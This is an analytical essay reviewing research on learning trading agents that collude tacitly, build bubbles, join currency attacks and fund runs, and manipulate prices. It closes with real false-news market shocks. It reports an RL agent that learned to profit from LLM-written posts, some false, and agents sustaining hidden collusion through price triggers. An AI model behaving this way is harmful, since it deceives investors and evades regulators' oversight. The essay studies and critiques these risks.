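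Random trading by others limits how well this works. If noise moves the price by about 50 cents (one standard deviation), cheating trips the $5.75 trigger 84 per cent of the time, and a false alarm occurs 7 per cent of the time. If noise moves the price by $5, the figures are 54 and 44 per cent, so the trigger is nearly useless. Dou and colleagues proved that rational traders can't sustain this kind of collusion when noise is high or when prices are already very efficient. In their simulations, reactive agents learned price triggers when noise and price efficiency were both low.

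The agents also earned more than competition would allow when noise was high, because of a flaw in how they learn. Aggressive trading has more variable results. Suppose cautious trading reliably earns 12, while aggressive trading earns 14 on average but sometimes loses 26. With a weight of 0.1 on the newest experience, one such loss lowers the table entry for aggressive trading from 14 to 10. The agent then switches to cautious trading and, unless it explores, never corrects the entry. A lucky result distorts the entry for less time, because the agent keeps using the strategy and the error averages out. When all the agents drop aggressive trading, they all make more money. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". He reports no collusion at noise levels between the low and high ranges.

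Patient agents, which put more weight on future profits, are better at collusion that relies on triggers, because the punishment lies in the future. Patience makes little difference to collusion that comes from learning bias. That bias is still a concern for markets because agents that learn from similar data may all make the same error. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the argument that naive traders can still produce an efficient market assumes that their errors are independent.

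### Why a shared bubble is difficult to hold together

Agents that trade cautiously together can do the same thing every day, but agents riding a bubble need to buy at one stage and sell at another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji identify two obstacles to this.

One is time inconsistency, which means that a plan can be worth following when the agents start it but not when it is time to sell. The temptation to abandon the plan grows with the bubble. Suppose each of two agents makes 10 by waiting for the agreed moment to sell and 12 by selling just before the other. If an agent that sells early is shut out of later bubbles and makes only 4 from each instead of 10, waiting is worthwhile as long as the agent values the next bubble at least 25 per cent as much as the current one. If the current bubble grows to five times the usual size, selling early brings an extra 10 instead of 2, but the agent still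 loses only 6 on each later bubble. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the agent values the next bubble at least 62.5 per cent as much as the current one.

The other obstacle is that an agent that breaks the plan is difficult to punish when no large bubble forms. This is probably partly because heavy selling hurts a rival only if the rival holds a lot of an overpriced asset. An agent with 20 units loses $100 if the price is $5 above value and falls back, but only $4 if the price is 20 cents above. An agent that stops the bubble from forming by letting the others pay for the early buying therefore faces little punishment.

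The trained agents got round these problems with what the paper calls compounded price-trigger rules. A simple trigger compares one price with one threshold, while a compounded rule makes later behaviour depend on several such tests. In an invented example, each agent buys on day 1, buys more on day 2 only if the price has already risen by $3, and sells everything at once if the price dips before the planned exit. An agent that skipped the early buying would stop the others from continuing, and an agent that sold early would set off a rush in which it could sell only part of its holdings at a good price. Each stage therefore gives the agents a reason to follow the plan in the stage before. Goldstein says that the mechanism somewhat resembles the earlier price triggers, but that sustaining such complex behaviour takes more than those triggers.

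The agents send each other no messages and share only the price, which everyone in the market can see. This creates a legal difficulty because, as Goldstein notes, regulators have traditionally acted against collusion only when they had evidence of communication or intent.

### When the bubbles appear

The agents settled on destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. The small model gives a sense of why. The strength of the feedback is k = λb, the amount by which yesterday's one-dollar rise lifts today's price. If the agents buy X units after the value rises by Δv, and sell them the next day, their profit per unit is

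kΔv − (1 − k)λX

The followers add kΔv to the price even if the agents don't move it. They also give back a fraction k of any price increase the agents cause, so only the remaining 1 − k is a cost to the agents. The most profitable purchase raises the price by kΔv / [2(1 − k)].

| Feedback k | Agents' best push on the price | Their profit | Peak above value with the agents | Peak above value without them |
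|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.40 |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| 0.8 | $4.00 | $32.00 | $4.80 | $1.60 |

These figures keep λ at 0.1 and the rise in value at $2. When feedback is weak, a bubble is barely profitable and the agents hardly affect its height, but when feedback is strong they triple it. A market could therefore look safe for years and then become unstable with the same agents in it, because more investors have started following prices. The model leaves out the problem of timing, because it treats the agents as one trader.

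Goldstein reports that the planning agents profited from the followers, and that prices were more volatile and more fragile than the asset's value justified. He gives no percentages for these effects, but percentages from a stylised market would not transfer to a real one, because they would depend on how many followers the researchers included and how strongly those followers responded. The important finding is that agents rewarded for profit reached this strategy at all, though only in simulated markets.

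### Do learning traders succeed at all?

To manipulate a market together, agents must be able to learn to trade well alongside each other. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) tested this in a more realistic market, calibrated to ten American stocks. Their agents used neural networks, which can handle any price or position. Earlier agents used tables, which allow only a limited number of values and can therefore distort what an agent learns. Each agent divided its money between one stock and a safe asset, aiming for the highest return over a single period.

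The researchers compared the agents with ideal traders who understood exactly how prices formed. Like the ideal traders, the agents bought more when public information pointed to higher returns, and traded more cautiously when they were large enough to move the price. They also made prices more accurate and the market more liquid. But as their number or their share of the wealth grew, they fell further behind the ideal traders, because they cut their positions too little as they got bigger and expanded them too much as competition increased.

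The cause was exploration, because each agent's random trial trades also move the price for everyone else. In the study's market, if the agents together hold a share h of a stock, its price is proportional to

(1 − h)^(−1/(1 − β))

where β describes how other investors' demand responds to the price. If β were 0.5, a random purchase that raised h from 10 to 12 per cent would lift the price by 4.6 per cent. The other agents would see a large movement with no news behind it and couldn't tell whether they had caused it themselves. Gufler and colleagues call this a learning externality, because one agent's experiments spoil the evidence that the others learn from.

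The warning that *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* drew from this study is based on comparing the agents with ideal traders. The agents helped when compared with a market without learning agents. The study also can't show whether such agents would build a bubble, because its design rules out collusion. The agents see only information that doesn't depend on past trades, so they can't react to a rival's behaviour, and they have no reason to plan because their goal covers only one period. The study does suggest that a price trigger would be hard to learn while other agents are still experimenting, since every random trade could look like cheating.

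*The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the planning paper, also gives reasons to doubt how much money AI traders can make. In its mathematical model of a market, human traders had private information and AI traders learned only from prices. The most sophisticated humans always earned more than the AI traders. Even the least sophisticated, who ignored the information in prices, earned more than the AI traders when their private information was very good or very poor. As more AI traders adopted the same learned strategy, the profit of each shrank towards zero.

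Unlike the planning agents, these AI traders have no private information about value and are each too small to affect the price, so none of them could start a bubble. The proof that they settle on a common strategy also requires their collective behaviour to affect prices and rewards only weakly, and strong feedback trading could violate that condition. The paper is better evidence that AI traders won't dominate ordinary trading than that a few large, well-informed ones couldn't manipulate the market.

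A 2023 simulation had a more hopeful result. Researchers trained reinforcement-learning agents on sets of market scenarios, varying the percentage that contained a bubble, and then tested them on new bubbles. Agents with experience of bubbles stopped following price trends and traded on value instead, and bubbles became fewer and smaller. Like the planning agents, these agents were seeking profit, but in this market they could make more by betting against a bubble than by following the trend.

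The two results are compatible. A trader facing an overpriced asset can sell it now or buy more and sell later, and the better choice depends on how many followers will keep buying and what other large traders will do. The 2023 agents learned to cope with the bubbles they encountered, while the planning agents could create bubbles and influence their rivals' behaviour.

Hong, Moinas and Pouget, in *Learning in Speculative Bubbles*, had people play a trading game in which bubbles should disappear if everyone reasons far enough ahead. Their theory predicts that learning eventually eliminates bubbles but that more experienced traders create more of them in the short run, and their experimental results were consistent with this. Like a Q-learning agent, the participants seemed to learn from their own rewards rather than by forming beliefs about others. If trading agents follow the same pattern,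 the outcome of a bubble simulation could depend on how long researchers train them.

### Does the result carry over to real markets?

Goldstein calls such simulations "quite credible" as a guide to real markets because a program can't distinguish a laboratory from a market. In his slides, he claims only that applying the results to real markets is less of a problem for simulations than for human experiments. This more cautious claim is easier to defend, since the same program can learn a different strategy among different traders.

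The followers are one of the more realistic parts of the model. Pearson, Yang and Zhang (2022), in *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*, used trading records from a large securities firm to study a bubble of 2007. A change in the tax on share trading first pushed up the price of put warrants, a type of put option, in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Investors who bought because prices had already risen then created the bubble. The case shows that a policy change can start this kind of buying, but it involved no learning agents. It also doesn't show whether investors would keep following prices after agents had repeatedly taken their money, as a planning agent needs them to.

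The assumption about the other agents is weaker. In the collusion paper, every speculator ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues say this helps both kinds of collusion but isn't strictly necessary. They argue that real firms may end up with similar programs, either because the firms build on the same underlying models or because nobody wants to start a race that would wipe out everyone's profit. The first reason is plausible, but the second is less so because firms would be tempted to build a better algorithm and profit until the others caught up, the same temptation that makes a bubble hard to hold together.

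Agents of different kinds may not cooperate at all. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning agent in a simulation of two sellers setting prices. The language model kept its price at 1.59 and reasoned that this would encourage cooperation. The Q-learning agent could not interpret this signal and kept changing its price, and the language model eventually cut its own to 1.51. The pair never settled on stable high prices. Timing a bubble together might be even harder for such mixed groups, because it is more complex than setting prices.

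Economists disagree about how alike AI traders will be. Brunnermeier's list of risks from AI in financial markets includes "pump and dump" collusion, in which AI traders push a price up and then sell. Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, replies that differences in how AI systems are built and trained weaken coordination. To illustrate this, he asked three chatbots to improve a nursery rhyme and got three different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because programs can write differently and still sell at the same moment, but his general point is consistent with the pricing experiment.

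Dou and colleagues found that collusion through price triggers gets harder as the number of speculators grows. Part of the difficulty is finding the strategy by chance. Suppose each agent makes a random trade 10 per cent of the time, choosing from five options that include buying heavily. Two agents will both try heavy buying in the same period about once in 2,500 periods, and three agents about once in 125,000. If they trade once a day, that takes about 10 years for two agents and 500 for three, and a single attempt would teach them little. If they trade once a minute, it takes about a week for two agents and 15 months for three.

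Planning should reduce the number of attempts an agent needs, because it can evaluate a sequence of trades without making all of them. Agents can also move towards a bubble in small steps. Even so, live learning is much more likely to produce bubbles that last minutes than months. Agents would have to learn to build slower bubbles in a simulator, where each agent would probably practise with copies of itself. It might learn to cooperate with those copies and then meet rivals in the real market that respond to different triggers.

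Evidence from real markets is thin. The collusion paper describes itself as qualitative and a "proof-of-concept". It also mentions a remark by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. His remark doesn't distinguish learned cooperation from programs that happen to follow similar rules. An investigator would need access to the programs to test whether each one trades differently after a price movement that suggests a rival has stopped cooperating.

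## Learning agents in currency attacks and fund runs

Agents that build a bubble together have to learn a sequence of purchases and sales, but in a currency attack or a run on a fund, each agent chooses only once whether to sell or hold. Selling may be profitable only if enough others sell too, because the agents' choices are strategic complements, as in a bank run.

### Two stable outcomes from the same facts

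*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) uses a simple game of this kind. A government has promised to hold its currency at a fixed rate, known as a peg. Two traders simultaneously decide whether to attack the peg by selling the currency. Attacking costs 18, and if the peg breaks, each attacker receives θ, which represents the pressure the currency is already under. When θ is 50, neither trader can break the peg alone, and one trader's profit is as follows:

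| | Other trader attacks | Other trader holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 32 | −18 |
| Hold off | 0 | 0 |

Each trader does best by copying the other, so once both attack or both hold off, neither gains by changing course alone. Economists call each outcome an equilibrium, so this game has multiple equilibria. The same currency can therefore remain stable or collapse, depending on what traders expect each other to do.

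With θ at 50, attacking is worthwhile if the other trader is more than 36 per cent likely to attack. With θ at 90, a 20 per cent chance is enough. A trader's expectations about the other matter only when θ is between 18 and 100. Below 18, even a successful attack loses money, and from 100 upwards one trader can break the peg alone.

### Sterling in 1992

Under the European exchange rate mechanism, governments agreed to keep their currencies within set limits of one another. Britain joined in October 1990 at a central rate of 2.95 German marks to the pound, with a floor of about 2.78. On 16 September 1992, as traders sold pounds heavily, the government raised interest rates from 10 to 12 per cent and announced a further rise to 15 per cent for the next day. The selling continued, and Britain left the mechanism that evening. By the end of the month a pound bought about 2.50 marks.

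A trader who expected this could borrow £100 million and sell it at the floor for 278 million marks. At 2.50 marks to the pound, those marks would buy £111.2 million, leaving a profit of about £11 million after interest. If the peg had held and the pound had risen by 1 per cent, the trader would have lost about £1 million. The bet was profitable on average if the chance of devaluation was above roughly 8 per cent. George Soros's fund reportedly sold about $10 billion worth of pounds and made around $1 billion.

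Each trader's selling also made devaluation more likely, which improved every other trader's bet. The Bank of England had to buy pounds at the floor with its reserves of foreign currency, so every sale left it with less to spend on the next one. The alternative was to raise interest rates during a recession, when most British mortgages had variable rates. The Treasury later estimated that the episode cost the public £3.3 billion.

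The outcome depended on politics as well as finance, because ministers had to decide how much hardship to accept to keep the peg, and traders were betting on that decision. Traders were also watching other governments and voters. Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty on European union in June, and France was due to vote on it four days after the pound's exit. The German central bank could have helped by cutting its interest rates sharply, but it was fighting inflation after reunification. Britain's governing Conservatives lost their reputation for economic competence, and they lost power in 1997.

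Many economists think the peg was already untenable and that speculators brought forward a devaluation that was coming anyway. Britain had joined at a high rate and needed lower interest rates, while Germany needed high ones. After leaving, Britain cut rates to 6 per cent by January 1993, and the economy recovered without a surge in inflation. Others, including the economist Maurice Obstfeld, argued that some pegs of the period were in the middle range, where an attack could break a peg that would otherwise have lasted. The French franc, which had lower inflation and strong German support, survived an attack the same month, although governments drastically widened the mechanism's limits the next year.

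The pound's peg was probably less likely to last than the franc's, but the speculators still influenced when it broke and how much the public lost. Like the Citigroup traders, they were people who had worked out the trade themselves.

### Yang's simulated currency attack

Yang tested whether Q-learning agents would learn to attack. His game follows a 1998 model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which each trader sees only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. The inaccuracy removes the multiple equilibria, and in theory each trader attacks whenever the estimate is above a single cut-off.

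The reason is easiest to see when the estimates are very accurate. A trader whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off thinks the other's is equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower, so the other is equally likely to attack or hold off. Attacking then earns θ/2 − 18 on average, which is zero when θ is 36.

The two agents started with no knowledge of the game. Their reward was the profit from each round, and their only record of earlier rounds was the estimates in their tables. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and recorded what the agents did once their choices had settled.

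In the simplest version, θ stayed fixed and the agents received no information about it. They rarely settled on attacking when θ was below 36 and almost always did when it was well above. This is to be expected if agents begin by choosing at random, because each then faces an opponent that attacks about half the time, and attacking pays on average only when θ is above 36. Once one agent attacks more often, the other's reward for attacking rises.

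Yang compares the agents with people in a separate study of similar games, who coordinated on the risky action only about 12 per cent of the time. The agents' rate varies from almost none to almost all as θ changes. An experiment by Szkup and Trevino, whose design Yang followed closely, is a more useful comparison. In Yang's version, θ changes every round, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50. A lower cut-off means more attacks.

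| Typical error in each trader's estimate | Cut-off in theory | Cut-off agents learned | Cut-off people used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 35.1 | 22.1 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 35.6 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 34.1 | 40.2 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 26.8 | 35.8 |

When the state of the economy was clear, people attacked more readily than the agents. Uncertainty made people more cautious and the agents bolder. These cut-offs imply that with no error, a person attacks in about 71 per cent of rounds and an agent in about 62 per cent. With the largest error, a person attacks in about 60 per cent and an agent in about 67 per cent. The differences are moderate, and under high uncertainty the agents still attacked less than fully rational traders would.

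Uncertainty encourages attacks partly because of the numbers Yang chose. A trader with a poor estimate of θ has to rely on its average value, 50, at which a joint attack is very profitable. In a market where most pegs were sound, a trader relying on the average would have reason to hold off, so poor information might discourage attacks.

### Would more transparency help?

As a remedy, Yang proposes giving traders more accurate private information. In his main setting, reducing the typical error in that information from 20 to 1 raises the agents' cut-off from 26.8 to 35.6, so each agent attacks in about 61 per cent of rounds instead of about 67 per cent.

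The benefit of better information depends on how fast the agents learn. The main setting gives the newest experience a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.1, the agents learned faster and attacked less overall, but better information made them attack more. They attacked in about 57 per cent of rounds when estimates were perfect (a cut-off of 41) and 40 per cent when estimates were poor (a cut-off of 63). A regulator who didn't know how the agents learned couldn't tell whether transparency would help.

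When a public announcement gave both agents the same poor estimate instead of separate ones, their cut-off rose from 26.8 to 32.4, so they attacked less. But the cut-off varied about twice as much from session to session, which made crises harder to predict. In the human experiment that Yang uses for comparison, public information made attacks more likely and more predictable.

Yang also replaced the estimates with random numbers unrelated to θ and concluded that the agents mistake noise for information. Some agents with private random numbers learned to attack when the number was low and hold off when it was high. But agents that all saw the same random number ignored it and always attacked, which was also profitable with θ averaging 50.

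### Runs on a mutual fund

A run can also happen when nobody profits from the collapse. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper from the European Central Bank, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw early and receive 1 each. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, using up 1.25 of assets for every 1 it pays out. An investor who stays receives

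2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who withdraw and θ, between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the fund's investments. Here a high θ is good news. If θ is 0.6, the payoff from staying falls as others leave.

| Others who withdraw | Payoff from staying | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Everyone does better if all 30 investors stay, but an investor who expects more than 20 others to withdraw should withdraw too. Withdrawing is always better below 0.5, and staying is always better above about 0.77. Between those values, either a full run or no run can be an equilibrium.

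The study's Q-learning investors all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. Like Yang's agents, they behaved as if each of the others independently had a 50% chance of withdrawing.

Anand and colleagues then added default risk. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff from staying unchanged. An investor who cares only about averages should behave as before, but the Q-learning investors now withdrew whenever θ was below about 0.85. In the model every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so needless runs rose from about 12 per cent to 70 per cent of the cases in which staying was better for everyone.

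The cause is how the agents learn from bad luck. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays. Staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. With the study's weight of 0.1 on the newest experience, five defaults in a row cut an agent's estimate of the payoff from staying from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from withdrawing. The chance of five defaults in any given five rounds is about 1 in 3,000, but the agents play 500,000 rounds. An agent that has switched to withdrawing rarely corrects the error. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so many agents lower their estimates at the same time.

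This is known as the hot stove effect, after the cat that gets burned once and then avoids cold stoves as well. Goldstein calls the same kind of error artificial stupidity, although in that case it raised the agents' profits and here it lowers them. When the researchers let investors recover 0.75 after a default and kept the average return the same, the cut-off fell by about 0.2. When they made all the investors active and let the fund run out of money, the cut-off rose to about 0.95. Slower learning delayed the runs but did not prevent them.

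### Language models in the same fund

The language-model investors were 30 separate calls to DeepSeek's R1 model, each with the same instructions. Default risk barely changed their decisions. They also correctly worked out how many withdrawals would make leaving worthwhile. For example, at a θ of 0.6, they arrived at 20 in their written reasoning, which matches the table.

In the middle range of θ, the investors disagreed about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to stay because that was best for all, some expected everyone to play safe, and some assumed the others were equally likely to do either. This led to a partial run whose size was hard to predict. When each investor instead received a slightly different private estimate of θ, all 30 reasoned that the others would follow a cut-off, and their withdrawals closely matched the theory.

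The comparison favours the language models, because their instructions contained the payoff formula, while the Q-learning agents had to discover the payoffs by playing. A real investor never receives such a formula, so the study is better evidence about how the two kinds of agent go wrong than about which is safer. The language models also withdrew less often when the instructions described the same choice without mentioning a fund or money.

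Anand and colleagues point out that each agent pursued its own goal as designed, yet the group reached a result that was bad for its members. In Yang's currency attack, by contrast, the attackers profit and others bear the loss. Charging agents for harm to outsiders might deter Yang's attackers, but it would not correct the fund investors' mistaken estimates.

### Why crises could become faster and more severe

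Danielsson and Uthemann use the same kind of game to argue that AI could make financial crises more intense. As Anand and colleagues summarise the argument, AI systems process information better and act faster than people, and they rely on common sources of data, so the financial system would switch more abruptly between calm and crisis.

The fund model shows how part of this follows. Suppose each investor's estimate of θ can be wrong by up to η in either direction. In equilibrium everyone withdraws when their estimate is below a cut-off θ*, which is about 0.57 with the study's numbers. The share who withdraw is

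(θ* − θ + η) / 2η

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If η is 0.05, a fall in θ from 0.58 to 0.56 raises withdrawals from about 42 to 62 per cent. If η is 0.01, the same fall raises them from about 10 per cent to everyone. Better information makes the run more sudden because investors reach the same conclusion at nearly the same moment. It doesn't make runs more common in this model, since the cut-off stays where it was.

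Investors in the fund model all choose at once, so the model doesn't measure how fast a run unfolds. If programs can act within seconds, a run that once took days could plausibly take minutes, leaving officials less time to respond. But that speed is closer to an assumption than a result of the model, because it depends on what the programs can do and how much authority their owners give them.

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could either destabilise the financial system or steady it, depending on how severe the shock is and what goals the programs have. A program that judges a fall to be temporary can profit by buying, which limits the fall. If it expects others to run, it can profit by selling before they do.

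The evidence that agents behave alike is mixed. The Q-learning investors in the fund moved together. The language models disagreed, even though they were copies of one model with identical instructions. They began to reason alike only when they received private estimates.

### Language models that herd less than people

An experiment at the Federal Reserve gives a more reassuring result. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models herd, which means ignoring their own information and following other traders. They repeated a 2009 experiment that had used 32 finance professionals, this time with four language models instead of people.

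The traders deal in an asset worth 50 if no news has arrived and either 0 or 100 if it has. After news, each trader sees the price, the earlier trades and a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. In one version, everyone knows that news has arrived. In the other, the market maker, who sets the price, doesn't know, so the price adjusts slowly and copying earlier traders can be profitable.

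| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint, news certain | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own hint, news uncertain | 51% | 97% |
| Herded, news certain | 5% | 0% |
| Herded, news uncertain | 6% | 0% |

Hansen and Lee suggest that greater use of AI advice could mean fewer price bubbles. But the people also rarely herded, so the difference between them and the AI is only five or six percentage points.

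The models also avoided herding partly because they made a mistake. In one round, after four purchases and one sale, the price was about 62. A model with a bad hint calculated that the asset was worth 30 and chose to sell. It had ignored the earlier purchases, which suggested that other traders had good news. Given those purchases, the asset was worth 83 on average, so even a trader with a bad hint should have bought.

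When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models herded in 47 per cent of decisions. Their average expected profit rose from 4 to about 15 per trade, partly because they had more chances to herd profitably. A trading firm would still have good reason to give such guidance, so the original result is weak evidence of how models that a firm has tuned for profit would behave.

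The models also showed human habits in how they responded to colour. When green marked a good hint and red a bad one, they followed their hints 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 51 per cent, and in a quarter of decisions the models traded against their hints whether they were good or bad.

In a discussion also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu questions how far the experiment applies to real markets. Almost everything an AI system knows is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private hint. The human results are also old, and the models may have learned not to herd from training material written by finance professionals. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may take better account of earlier trades.

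In the fund, each withdrawal lowers the payoff of everyone who stays, which makes a run dangerous. The experiment also leaves this out, since earlier sales matter in it only because they carry information about the asset. An investor in the fund can have good reason to leave even after learning nothing new about the investments, so a model that never copies other people's opinions could still join a run.

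### Joining a run and starting one

An investor who expects 25 of the others to leave the fund at a θ of 0.6 is right to leave, even without wanting a run or planning to influence anyone. The withdrawal makes the run slightly larger and so amplifies the shock, but a cautious person would do the same.

Starting a run means selling in order to change what others do. Neither Yang's agents nor the fund investors could do this deliberately, because in each case everyone chose at the same time and didn't respond to one another's past moves. Yang's agents come closer, since there are only two of them and an attack in the middle range needs both. They learned from their rewards that attacking together is profitable, but neither could attack first to get the other to join.

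Yang's game would allow it with a small change, in which one trader moves first and the other sees the move. If θ is 25, the second trader earns 7 by joining an attack and nothing by holding off, so it joins, and the first trader can expect 7 as well. If both choose at once, a trader who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold off loses 5.5 on average by attacking. Making the first move visible lowers the cut-off for attacking from 36 to 18 and raises the share of rounds with an attack from about 61 to 74 per cent. A Q-learning agent could learn this by trial and error, because attacks that others can see would bring it more reward than hidden ones.

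In 2004 the economists Giancarlo Corsetti, Amil Dasgupta, Morris and Shin modelled a currency market with one large trader and many small ones. The large trader's presence made the small traders more willing to attack the currency, though sometimes only slightly. The effect was much stronger when the small traders could see what the large one had done. A learning agent would need a similarly large position, or a reputation that made others follow it, to profit more from starting a run than from waiting to join one.

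## Trading on news and political events the trader can influence

In 1992, currency traders bet on what British ministers would decide, and influenced the decision only by selling pounds. A trader with other means could intervene more directly, by spreading a rumour about a political event, pressuring the people who report it, or causing it.

An agent could learn to do this if the three conditions described earlier also held outside the market. It would need a position that gains from the event, a way to change the event or what people believe about it, and feedback that connects the resulting profit to its actions.

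### What a change in the odds is worth

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket make it easy to take such a position. They offer event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price is roughly the chance that traders give the event. Suppose someone holds N contracts and can raise the chance of the event by Δ at a cost of c. Doing so is worth, on average,

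NΔ − c

For a trader holding 100,000 contracts, raising the event's probability by 2 percentage points is worth $2,000. This calculation, like the earlier worked example, leaves out the harm to other people. A trader with a small stake gains the most by influencing unlikely events. At half a cent each, $100 buys 20,000 contracts, and raising the probability by one percentage point is worth $200.

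Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, distinguish the "structural risk" that a trader can influence the event from the "informational risk" that a trader will misuse a secret. An example of informational risk is the case of a soldier whom American authorities have accused of using classified information to bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A trader who only knows a secret exploits a shock, but one who can influence the event may also make the shock worse.

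### A trading agent that can post on social media

*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) tests whether a reinforcement-learning agent would learn to "pump and dump", which means talking up a stock one owns and then selling it. The agent controlled a language model that wrote social media posts. Byrd believes the study is the first of its kind.

The simulated exchange replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund over five days. The learning agent acted about every 30 seconds, using its holdings and recent snapshots of the order book to choose two numbers. The first number set how many shares to buy or sell. The second, between −1 and 1, set the tone of the agent's next post. The program turned the second number into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, with a list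 of recent orders and an instruction to write as an opinionated stock analyst. The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. It was not told to mislead anyone, nor was it told what the second number did.

The agent's audience was a single "sentiment trader" that followed a fixed rule. About once a minute, it randomly sampled recent posts, used another language model to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the strongest label. Byrd had already filled the feed with posts that Llama wrote about the real orders.

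The learning method used neural networks instead of a table, so the agent could choose any quantity and any tone. One network picked the actions, and two others estimated their long-run reward. Byrd trained the agent on the same hour of trading five times, then tested it on that hour.

| Set-up | Learning agent's average profit per day | Sentiment trader's average profit per day |
|---|---|---|
| Each trading without the other | $518 | $11 |
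| Both in the market, no posts by the agent | $533 | −$17 |
| Both in the market, agent posting | $803 | −$20 |

Posting raised the agent's average profit by about 50 per cent, with gains in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to move prices in its favour.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the 50 per cent figure makes it seem. Results varied so much that, if the 180 trials in each set-up were independent, the $270 difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Comparing the same days with and without posts might give a clearer answer, but Byrd reports no significance test. The sentiment trader lost only about $2.50 more per day when the agent posted, so nearly all of the agent's extra profit must have come from the replayed orders, which can't react to anything. This could happen if the sentiment trader's purchases nudged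 the price and the agent then sold to others, but Byrd doesn't report price movements. The agent also added only about two posts a minute to a feed that already received at least a hundred a minute.

Another weakness is that Byrd tested the agent on the same hour he trained it on. That hour always replays the same orders, so an agent can partly memorise it. When he tested the agent without posts on a later half hour, its average profit fell to about $20. He did not run that test with posts.

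The study shows more convincingly how little such an agent has to understand. The agent chose only a tone, and the language model supplied the claims, some of them false. One post reported a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened and accused other traders of a pump and dump. No part of the system both decided to deceive and knew what the deception was. This makes intent even harder to prove, a difficulty Byrd raised in his work on spoofing.

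### Real markets react to false political news

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell from 14,697 to 14,554, or about 1 per cent, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED (2013) cites a Reuters estimate that the fall briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. The AP and the White House denied the report within minutes, and prices recovered almost as quickly as they had fallen.

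Trading programs probably did some of the selling. According to The Week's *The AP Twitter hack*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation blamed software that monitors headlines. The false report never appeared on the AP's own news wire, so a person or program that checked the wire before trading would have had reason to doubt it.

A trader with a $100 million bet against American shares could have made about $1 million by closing it at the lowest point. The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility, which suggests a political motive.

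The rumour of 7 April 2025 moved prices much further, without any hacking. American shares had been falling since President Trump announced tariffs on 2 April. That morning, a television interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett avoided answering. Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*, traced what followed.

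| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:30 | Hassett gives his answer |
| 10:09 | Share prices start to rise |
| 10:11 | An account called Hammer Capital posts on X that Hassett said Trump was considering a pause |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an account with 850,000 followers, repeats it |
| About 10:14 | Presenters on CNBC, a business channel, discuss it on air |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls it "fake news" |
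| 10:38 | A White House account denies it |

*False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) describes how the S&P 500 rose by more than 7 per cent and then lost nearly all of the gain. Share values swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025). The X account Hammer Capital had about a thousand followers and the kind of verification badge that X sells to subscribers.

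Prices started rising two minutes before the first known post, so X can't have been the original source. Hammer Capital later said that trading desks had been passing the headline around since 10:09. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement had helped convince them the headline was real. The rumour was therefore causing the price rise that made it more believable. A trader could make a false report more believable by buying heavily just before it spread.

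On 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day pause for every country except China. Whether Monday's rally influenced him is unknown, but it had shown how much investors would welcome a pause.

The two episodes are strong evidence that a short false message can move the whole market before anyone corrects it. Neither involved an agent that had learned to send such a message, and it is unclear whether either source held a position that gained from it.

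### A bombing to make put options pay

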